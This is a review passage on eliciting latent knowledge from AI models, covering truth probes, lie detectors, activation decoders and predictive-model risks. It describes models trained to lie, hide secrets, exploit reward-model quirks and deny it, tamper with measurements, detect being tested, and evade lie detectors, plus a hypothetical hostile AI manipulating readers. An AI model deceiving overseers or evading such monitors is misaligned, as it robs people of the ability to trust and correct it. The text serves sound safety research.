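The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

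L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. The result for the model UnifiedQA was more suggestive. When Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new one, the model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% but the accuracy of CCS did not drop, so the activations apparently still held right answers that the model had stopped giving.

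However, the loss never refers to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of words, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero.

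The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Many CCS probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by that word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted that opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt only explained that Alice always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism, and almost half the probes gave her wrong answer for companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion as such. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by detecting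 whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results with CCS on plain statements and their negations. Their probes reached a very low loss with an accuracy of 50 to 57%, usually by detecting which sentence contained a negation. They also explain that stricter consistency rules would not be enough, because the probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, including the claim that a statement is "true and commonly believed". Farquhar and colleagues expect a related problem in capable models. Such a model probably represents what various groups of people believe, because this helps it predict their writing. Those beliefs are also roughly consistent, so a search for consistency could find a human simulator.

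### Alice, Bob and harder questions

A probe trained on labeled easy questions might do better, if it stays accurate when the model starts giving wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

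The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn either. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have had an AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

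CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions. This fell to 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, even though such a method is meant to learn from unlabelled hard questions. Results again depended on layer depth. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while some in later layers tracked what the model was about to output.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly set aside. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any prompt that produced an unusual pattern. The best version needed no examples of untruthful answers and distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

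This is encouraging evidence that a model can keep a representation of the right answer while giving a wrong one. But these models had already learned the right answers before a short round of training taught them to give wrong ones, and the largest had only 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights). A model that had learned to mislead over a long training run might not represent the right answer so separately from the wrong one.

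### Fake diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original vault problem. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a list called a vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then each run several lines of code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one example the robber has taken the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate a diamond because a hard rock is in its place and the code has overwritten the shine and printing measurements.

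Some of the programs are simple enough that the measurements are always right. These programs form the trusted set, which represents cases people understand. In the rest, which form the untrusted set, tampering sometimes succeeds. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and then tried to separate the real diamonds from the fake ones without using any labels from the untrusted set.

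The most reliable technique looked for evidence of tampering. Some tampering attempts fail and leave the measurements in conflict, with one showing a diamond and another not. A probe can learn to tell these cases from trusted ones, and may then also score cases where the tampering fully succeeded as suspicious. This works only if failed attempts leave traces for the probe to learn from, which would not happen with a system that tampered only when it was sure of success.

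Four techniques clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues write that none of the four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but their summary table lists all four as close. The other datasets were harder. One contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may forge the evidence an auditor sees. The tampering probe did best on these stories but was far from perfect, and probes trained only on trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether a function that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a classifier trained on the true answers on this dataset, but the models were also poor at predicting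 the test results, so they may have had little knowledge to read.

### Lies on request and lies from training

Since 2025 most of this work has concerned deception in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% in models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% in versions of the larger models that reason before answering. They also found between 20 and almost 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, so it is less likely that a probe has found a single "lie" signal.

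Probes transfer unevenly to new kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), they transferred well between most domains, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on lies that flatter the user and lies told in situations where a false answer was expected. Training on all the domains together restored good performance, so a shared direction exists, but training a probe on one domain may not recover it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) concluded that developers should choose probes for particular threats. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by up to 0.108.

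*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the broadest test so far. It applied four lie detectors to 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes. The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads the activations while the model gives its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was another AI that read the model's written reasoning.

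When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One type of model acts on a belief that the user is a woman, for example by using feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5.

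| Detector | Lies on request | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The AI that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but this overstates its ability because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The Apollo probe failed partly because it was poorly calibrated. Its AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold that the researchers had set on ordinary conversations did not suit these models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues traced this result to a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The corrected figure is 73.2%.

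Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing models. But they think detectors are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Their tests did not include models trained to defeat the detectors. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a model learned through such training to evade the method used to read its knowledge.

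A detector of false statements can also miss deception that doesn't involve them. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### What probes pick up instead of truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that earlier probes had mistaken for truth. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether eight earlier probes would mark the characters' answers as false. Most did well while the true answers came from an ordinary assistant, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on the model Llama 3.3 70B. But those probes might only have been recognising the instruction to play a character. When von Klinski and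 colleagues placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, one version of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

They then built tests in which truth conflicts with a feature that usually accompanies it. In one, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes compare a correct answer in round brackets with an incorrect one in square brackets. Seven of the eight probes tended to rate the incorrect answer higher, with scores from 0.03 to 0.39, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The eighth passed this test but consistently rated incorrect answers above correct ones in another.

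Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this with better training data. They trained a plain linear probe on simple facts and on questions the model was told to answer wrongly, so that the obedient answer was false. This probe scored 0.976 with the characters on Llama 3.3 70B and above 0.9 on the two other models. Its perfect scores on the conflict tests are less impressive, because its training data targeted those conflicts. On one of the other models, a Did-You-Lie probe also scored almost perfectly on all the conflict tests but only 0.17 with the characters, so there are probably more such features to find.

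### MechELK

Another way to avoid accidental correlations is to keep only features that affect the model's answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, proposed a method for this in three stages:

- "Locate" uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features of which few are active at once. It selects the features that differ most between a prompt with the correct answer attached and prompts with wrong ones. It also picks the layer where copying in activations from the correct prompt most increases the probability of the correct answer.
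- "Verify" nudges each feature up and down and keeps those that make the correct answer sufficiently more likely.
- "Elicit" adds the remaining features to the model's activations and records the answer it now gives.

Park and colleagues report that MechELK identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. That figure appears only in their abstract, without a breakdown. They also give average accuracies of 84.7% for MechELK, 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for an ordinary probe, but the results in their main table average about 83%, 74% and 68%.

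More seriously, every stage of MechELK needs the correct answer as an input. The method searches for whatever pushes the model towards that answer and then applies it, so success does not show that the model knew the answer. A natural check would be to supply a wrong answer and count how often the method "elicited" it, but Park and colleagues report no such control. As it stands, MechELK might help researchers study where a known fact is stored in a network, but it cannot be used on a question that nobody can answer.

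### The model's belief or a person's opinion?

In the experiments on statements and questions, people already knew the answers, so a probe that read what the model believes could get the same score as one that read what a well-informed person would say. The quirky models rule out a probe that follows Bob, but Alice is well informed, so a probe for her opinion would get full marks on every test. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded any question on which the assistant's normal answer differed from the accepted one, so their probe might be reading either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements carried over to logical combinations and short questions, but concluded that the probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

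Questions that the model gets wrong could help to distinguish a probe for its beliefs from a probe for informed opinion. If the model consistently gives a mistaken answer and has no reason to lie, the first probe should repeat the mistake and the second should correct it. Researchers usually remove these questions to make sure that the model knows the answers to the rest.

ELK is more concerned with the opposite case, in which the model is right and people are wrong. Researchers can imitate this case with evaluators whose mistakes they understand. They would train the probe only on questions that these evaluators answer correctly, then test it on questions they get wrong. The measurement-tampering datasets do this with automatic measurements instead of evaluators. The results there are mixed, so probes trained on easy cases may not follow the truth. Even if a probe did well, it might have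 found the opinion of some better-informed evaluator rather than the model's belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. In their example, an investor has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices, and forecasts well by reversing everything the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys shares on the opposite view. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from a model's activations without the model ever using those answers. To rule this out, researchers have to change the state the probe reads and check that the model's other predictions change to match.

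Cooney and colleagues point out that checking beliefs in a model that lies is also partly circular. To build a test, someone first has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is a form of lie detection. The test cases are therefore lies that some existing method can expose, and a probe's score on them may overstate how well it would detect other lies.

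## Can models be made to put hidden knowledge into words?

A probe scores one property that a researcher chose in advance, so it cannot reveal a fact that nobody thought to look for, but a reporter that answers in sentences might. Since 2024 researchers have trained language models to describe other models' activations and to review their own answers honestly. These methods have recovered secrets that researchers planted in models. They also produce false details, and it is often hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the activations or from a good guess.

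### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, which they called LatentQA. Their method, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, works as follows:

1. An existing language model writes an instruction that gives the target model some trait, such as talking like a pirate. It also writes questions about the trait, with answers.
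2. The target model processes the instruction or a conversation that follows it, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
3. A second model, the decoder, receives those activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training adjusts the decoder's weights to make the right answer more likely.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider mix of tasks. Their decoder, called an Activation Oracle, starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers take its own activation at each placeholder, h, and add one of the target's activations, v:

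h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a similar influence. For example, if h were (3, 4), which has length 5, and v were (0, 10), the formula would add (0, 5).

The training set has about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, the oracle must reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. These examples can be made from any text without human labels. The rest are the LatentQA questions and yes/no questions adapted from seven existing datasets. Adding each type of task generally improved results on new tasks. None of the activations came from a model with a secret, so the oracle must generalise well beyond its training to uncover one.

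### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a set of models for testing this. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it:

- The "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data.
- The "side constraint" model follows an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that arrives in the prompt in encoded form. It never reveals the instruction.
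- The "user gender" models give advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

The models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt. A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction.

Some of the methods that helped the auditor used only the model's input and output text. The best of these had the model continue a partly written text instead of answering a question. With them, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but identified the secret word much less often.

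Other methods read the activations, for example by finding which tokens the middle layers favoured or by using a sparse autoencoder. These usually helped the auditor, but less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original models, which had not learned any secret. This helped only with the encoded instruction, and only slightly, because the original model could already partly decode it.

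A secret is present in a model's activations only while the model is using it. A model can refuse a direct request for its secret without using the secret. Cywiński and colleagues think this is why reading the activations worked so poorly for the secret word when the model was asked for it directly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the same models, asking a single direct question for each kind of secret. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets, but on the third, having the model continue a text still worked better than any method that examined its internals.

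### An honest persona in the same model

A decoder is a separate model that has to learn to interpret another model's activations. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to report on itself. The researchers add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The model answers the user with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and insert a marker and an instruction to review the answer. The altered model, which they call the honest persona, writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Since the adapter is off while the model answers, training the persona cannot change what users see.

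The training data must not produce a human simulator. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the model could learn to imitate that person. Dietz and colleagues therefore had a stronger AI write two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, such as flattering the author of an essay. The stronger AI then reviewed the answers knowing which instructions had produced them. This approach resembles the better-informed evaluators in the 2021 ELK report and has the same weakness, because the persona could learn to imitate a reviewer who knows how the test works.

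The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden objective. Its training had taught it that the systems that score AI answers have certain odd preferences, such as favoring answers that mention a country's population in brackets. These preferences were fictional, but the model had also learned to exploit them and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers failed | Clean answers passed | Average |
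|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The persona scored 96%, compared with 50% for the model without the adapter and 72% for an outside reader on the same measure. The baseline of "near 0%" in the abstract comes from a different measure.

The persona's reviews often described the fictional preferences, and many named the invented study where the model had learned them, so the persona was reporting knowledge that an outside reader did not have. But it may not have been reporting why the model gave a particular answer. It shares the model's weights, so it could have reread the answer and recognised one of the preferences. The best-scoring version also recomputes the activations for the answer with the adapter switched on. In versions that kept the original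 activations, the average fell to between 85% and 87%.

The persona could also detect kinds of misbehaviour it had not been trained on. On Qwen3-14B it classified 90.6% of such cases correctly, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. However, it detected invented statistics very poorly without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented statistic as false, in which case it has no latent knowledge to report.

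### Descriptions without labelled answers

LatentQA and the honest persona both learn from answers that someone else wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mostly replaces those answers with a reconstruction objective. One model turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a second model turns the paragraphs back into an activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for reducing the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The hope is that if the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, it will also describe what the activation represents.

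Some results are also more convincing because nobody has to choose a question. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle could just give a plausible answer. A description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched to it. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

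Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

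In another test, an AI auditor investigated a model with the same kind of hidden objective as the one Dietz and colleagues used. With the descriptions, it could discover the objective without seeing any of the model's training data, which auditors with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably do. Descriptions of a later layer, however, included individual preferences but not the idea that connected them.

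These descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (summer 2026) reports that in the Opus 4.6 descriptions, 64% of claims about general themes and 24% of claims about specific details were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and checking them by other means.

Rewarding accurate reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions. Before that training begins, both models learn from Claude's guesses about what the target would be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested deliberately false guesses, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In the resulting pair, 99.3% of claims were false or implausible, yet the pair explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal pair. Over 92% of the normal pair's claims were also false or implausible.

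One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which greatly helps reconstruction. In a more encouraging experiment, every guess initially ended with a call to destroy Carthage, but training soon removed it. So the reward seems to remove statements that carry no information about the activation, but it can keep false statements that carry some.

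Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to make such errors easier to catch. Their method reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate, unmodified model answer questions using only that reconstruction, which people can inspect. However, this seems better suited to finding out what a model has read than what it has concluded.

### Reading or guessing?

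A decoder can answer correctly by finding the target model's own conclusion in its activations, which is what ELK requires. But it might also answer correctly without doing this, by reconstructing the text the target was processing and working out the answer from that, or by relying on its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that some standard tests do not distinguish between reading knowledge out of a model's activations and answering from the input text alone. In one test, the decoder receives activations from a text about the United States and has to name the country's currency. A LatentQA decoder averaged 64% on questions like this, and so did an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text.

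They then trained a target model on facts about invented people's favourite foods and drinks. The decoders got none of these facts right, although the target knew them. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the decoder, the LatentQA decoder gave the answer it had been taught 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of this was probably luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the decoder could not have read the facts from the target's activations, because the target didn't know them.

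Activation Oracles did somewhat better on a similar test about invented people whose favourite foods and games were real. Oracles for openly available models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for a decoder with no special training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%.

Another way to test whether an oracle is reading a model's knowledge or guessing is to keep the words the same and change what the model knows. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model either a complete maths problem or a version with some information missing. They inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into its reasoning on either version, and gave the oracle only the activations for those words. The activations differed because the model had different information, but the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information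 was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

On questions about topics censored in China, the oracle did as well or better when it received no activations. It had more success at choosing among four reasons why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the same words, but there were only 15 questions.

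Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to discourage guessing. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another AI write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer from the activations for the first part. This produced more specific answers and the largest single improvement in their overall score, but the oracles still frequently made things up. They also found that some earlier results had looked worse than they were because the oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, for example, the original oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83.

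Asking the same question several times can also help. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. A decoder can also make the same mistake every time, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, the oracle predicted that a model was about to output "the number 10" for arithmetic problems with answers as different as 138 and −8369.

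### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

If a decoder reveals why a model behaves as it does, it should help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, and another AI looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. One model, for example, kept making the same coding mistake, apparently because the names of a function's parameters misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake.

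The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also examine the target model's activations up to five times, using an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviour, but here none of them improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

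The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, a description of the activations referred to "a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the parameter names caused the behaviour. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most outputs mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might explain it, but the predictor could usually see both in the transcript already. Hardly any outputs stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

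CHIVE leaves open the possibility that activations contain latent knowledge and that decoders can find it. Its questions are about what causes a model's behaviour, while ELK concerns facts such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Many of the behaviours were also simple enough for a capable reader to explain from the transcript. A tool that adds nothing in simple cases could still help where the transcript is misleading, which is where ELK matters most.

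The result weakens the case for trusting decoders where nobody can check them. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass a permission check. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought this was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that people should treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

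They also trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using the measured outcomes as labels. The models improved even on kinds of cases that weren't in the training data. Because the labels come from running the model rather than from a person's judgement, they avoid the evaluator mistakes that make honest reporting hard to train. But they exist only for questions that someone can answer by running the model again.

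### From planted secrets to facts nobody knows

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know the right answer, so they can use it to choose their questions, layers and settings. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used separate test prompts to pick the better of two questions for each kind of secret. Researchers could not choose this way if they were looking for a fact that nobody knows.

A planted secret may also be unusually easy to find. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in a model's activations even when the subject does not come up. In an early draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and user gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective on Taboo. The final models were trained on at least ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, but each secret still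 came from a single short round of training. Knowledge that a model builds up over its whole training might be spread more widely through the network.

The Activation Oracles also learned from the original models, before the researchers added any secrets. If a model acquired its latent knowledge during its main training, there may be no earlier version without it. Natural language autoencoders provide some evidence that such a version isn't always needed, since the autoencoder that revealed the hidden objective started as a copy of the model that had it.

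A more basic difficulty is that all these secrets are easy to put into words. "Gold", "reply in Polish" and "the user is a woman" are concepts that the model, the decoder and the researchers share. In the hardest version of ELK, a model might represent a theft in terms that match no human concept. A decoder trained on human text and on answers written by other AIs could then act as a human simulator again, fluently describing what a well-informed person would believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot express some of the information in its activations, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

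A more informative test would use facts that the target knows but that neither the decoder nor the people who label its training data know. Li and colleagues suggest using a target whose training data is more recent than the decoder's. If the decoder correctly described events from after its own training data ended, and the target's input did not mention them, it could not have relied on its own knowledge. Researchers could check the answers against the historical record, while the decoder would be in much the same position as people who ask a more knowledgeable AI about something they cannot observe.

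## Why ask a model to predict a world without other AIs?

Probes and decoders sometimes recover a model's latent knowledge, but nobody can yet rely on them for questions that people can't check. Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to get useful work from a predictor without solving ELK. They would describe a situation in which a recording from the model's "camera" would be useful, then ask only for what the model learned to produce, a prediction of that recording. The plan becomes dangerous if the situation contains other AIs. One of them might have written the predicted text, or their forecasts might affect the events the model is predicting.

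### Borrowing work from imagined researchers

The predictor in the vault was dangerous because a search procedure used it to choose plans whose video looked good. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this kind of planning probably requires access to latent knowledge. But people could also use a predictor to generate documents that nobody has written, and Hubinger and colleagues' main example is AI safety research. Someone could give the model the opening of a report by excellent human researchers who have had years to work on a problem, and have it predict the rest. To do this well, the model would have to work out what such researchers would find.

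The wording of a prompt matters because the model predicts a likely document, which may not be the best one it could produce. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model replied that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to contain one.

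Both prompts are observation conditionals. The second tells the model that a document claiming to solve the problem exists, but doesn't establish that the solution works or that a human wrote it.

### Predicting the work of other AIs

The better the requested document, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to an exceptionally strong game of chess. If the game was played in 1990, the players were most likely outstanding humans, but if it was played in 2022 and was strong enough, at least one player was almost certainly a computer. A good predictor would reason about research in the same way.

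Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that human researchers will publish a convincing solution to alignment within a year, and 1 in 1,000 that a powerful hostile AI will publish something that looks like one in order to manipulate its readers. If a convincing solution has appeared, and these are the only explanations, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is 10/11, or about 91%. Given that condition, the predictor would predict the text that AI would write.

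Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict hostile superintelligent AIs before any exist. This could happen even if the training data contains no text by such an AI. The model only has to assign some probability to one existing, and a request for an achievement that is unlikely for humans raises that probability.

The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. It would be unwise to trust this person's work, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. A weak predictor would presumably imitate a superintelligence badly, so its attempts at manipulation might fail, but Hubinger and colleagues think even its best guess could be dangerous.

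In an early hint of the problem, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, since OpenAI had trained that version to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to call itself an AI. Still, as AIs write more of the internet, a predictor should assign a higher probability to any given text having come from one.

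### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor could cause harm even if it never modeled a hostile author, because people act on its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. Suppose a company's shares will cost $100 in a year if nobody publishes a forecast. Investors trust the model, so if it forecasts less than $100 they sell, and the price ends at about $80. If it forecasts $100 or more they buy, and the price ends at about $120.

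A forecast of $100 would now be wrong, because it would push the price to $120. Forecasts of $80 and $120 would both come true. These are the two fixed points, meaning forecasts that are still correct after people have read them.

A model that chooses the forecast with the best expected score will choose the more predictable outcome. Suppose the price after a sell-off typically differs from $80 by $2, while the price after a boom typically differs from $120 by $15. The expected squared error is then about 4 for the lower forecast and 225 for the higher one, so the model forecasts a crash and causes it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because highly predictable worlds are not usually good ones. For example, a world with living people is harder to predict than one where they have died.

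If people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, the model would do best by forecasting predictable futures that only look good. Some bad forecasts would come true anyway. For example, even if investors all prefer the price to rise, each is better off selling after reading that it will fall.

In some cases, no forecast can be right. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the closest the model can get to 90% without triggering extra care, but this prediction also leads to the most deaths.

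*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this conflict is general. When a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after making that report. For questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers can design scoring rules that bring the best report as close as they like to a fixed point, if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

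It is uncertain whether a language model would learn to choose its predictions this way. Its predictions never affected its training text, so training didn't reward it for influencing events. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that training didn't teach it to ignore its influence either, because the text contains no cases where its predictions should have affected the world and did not. Hudson adds that pressure to choose predictions this way could come from outside ordinary training, for example if economic competition favours the predictors with the best records.

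### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by influencing its readers:

1. People ask it to predict some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer o.
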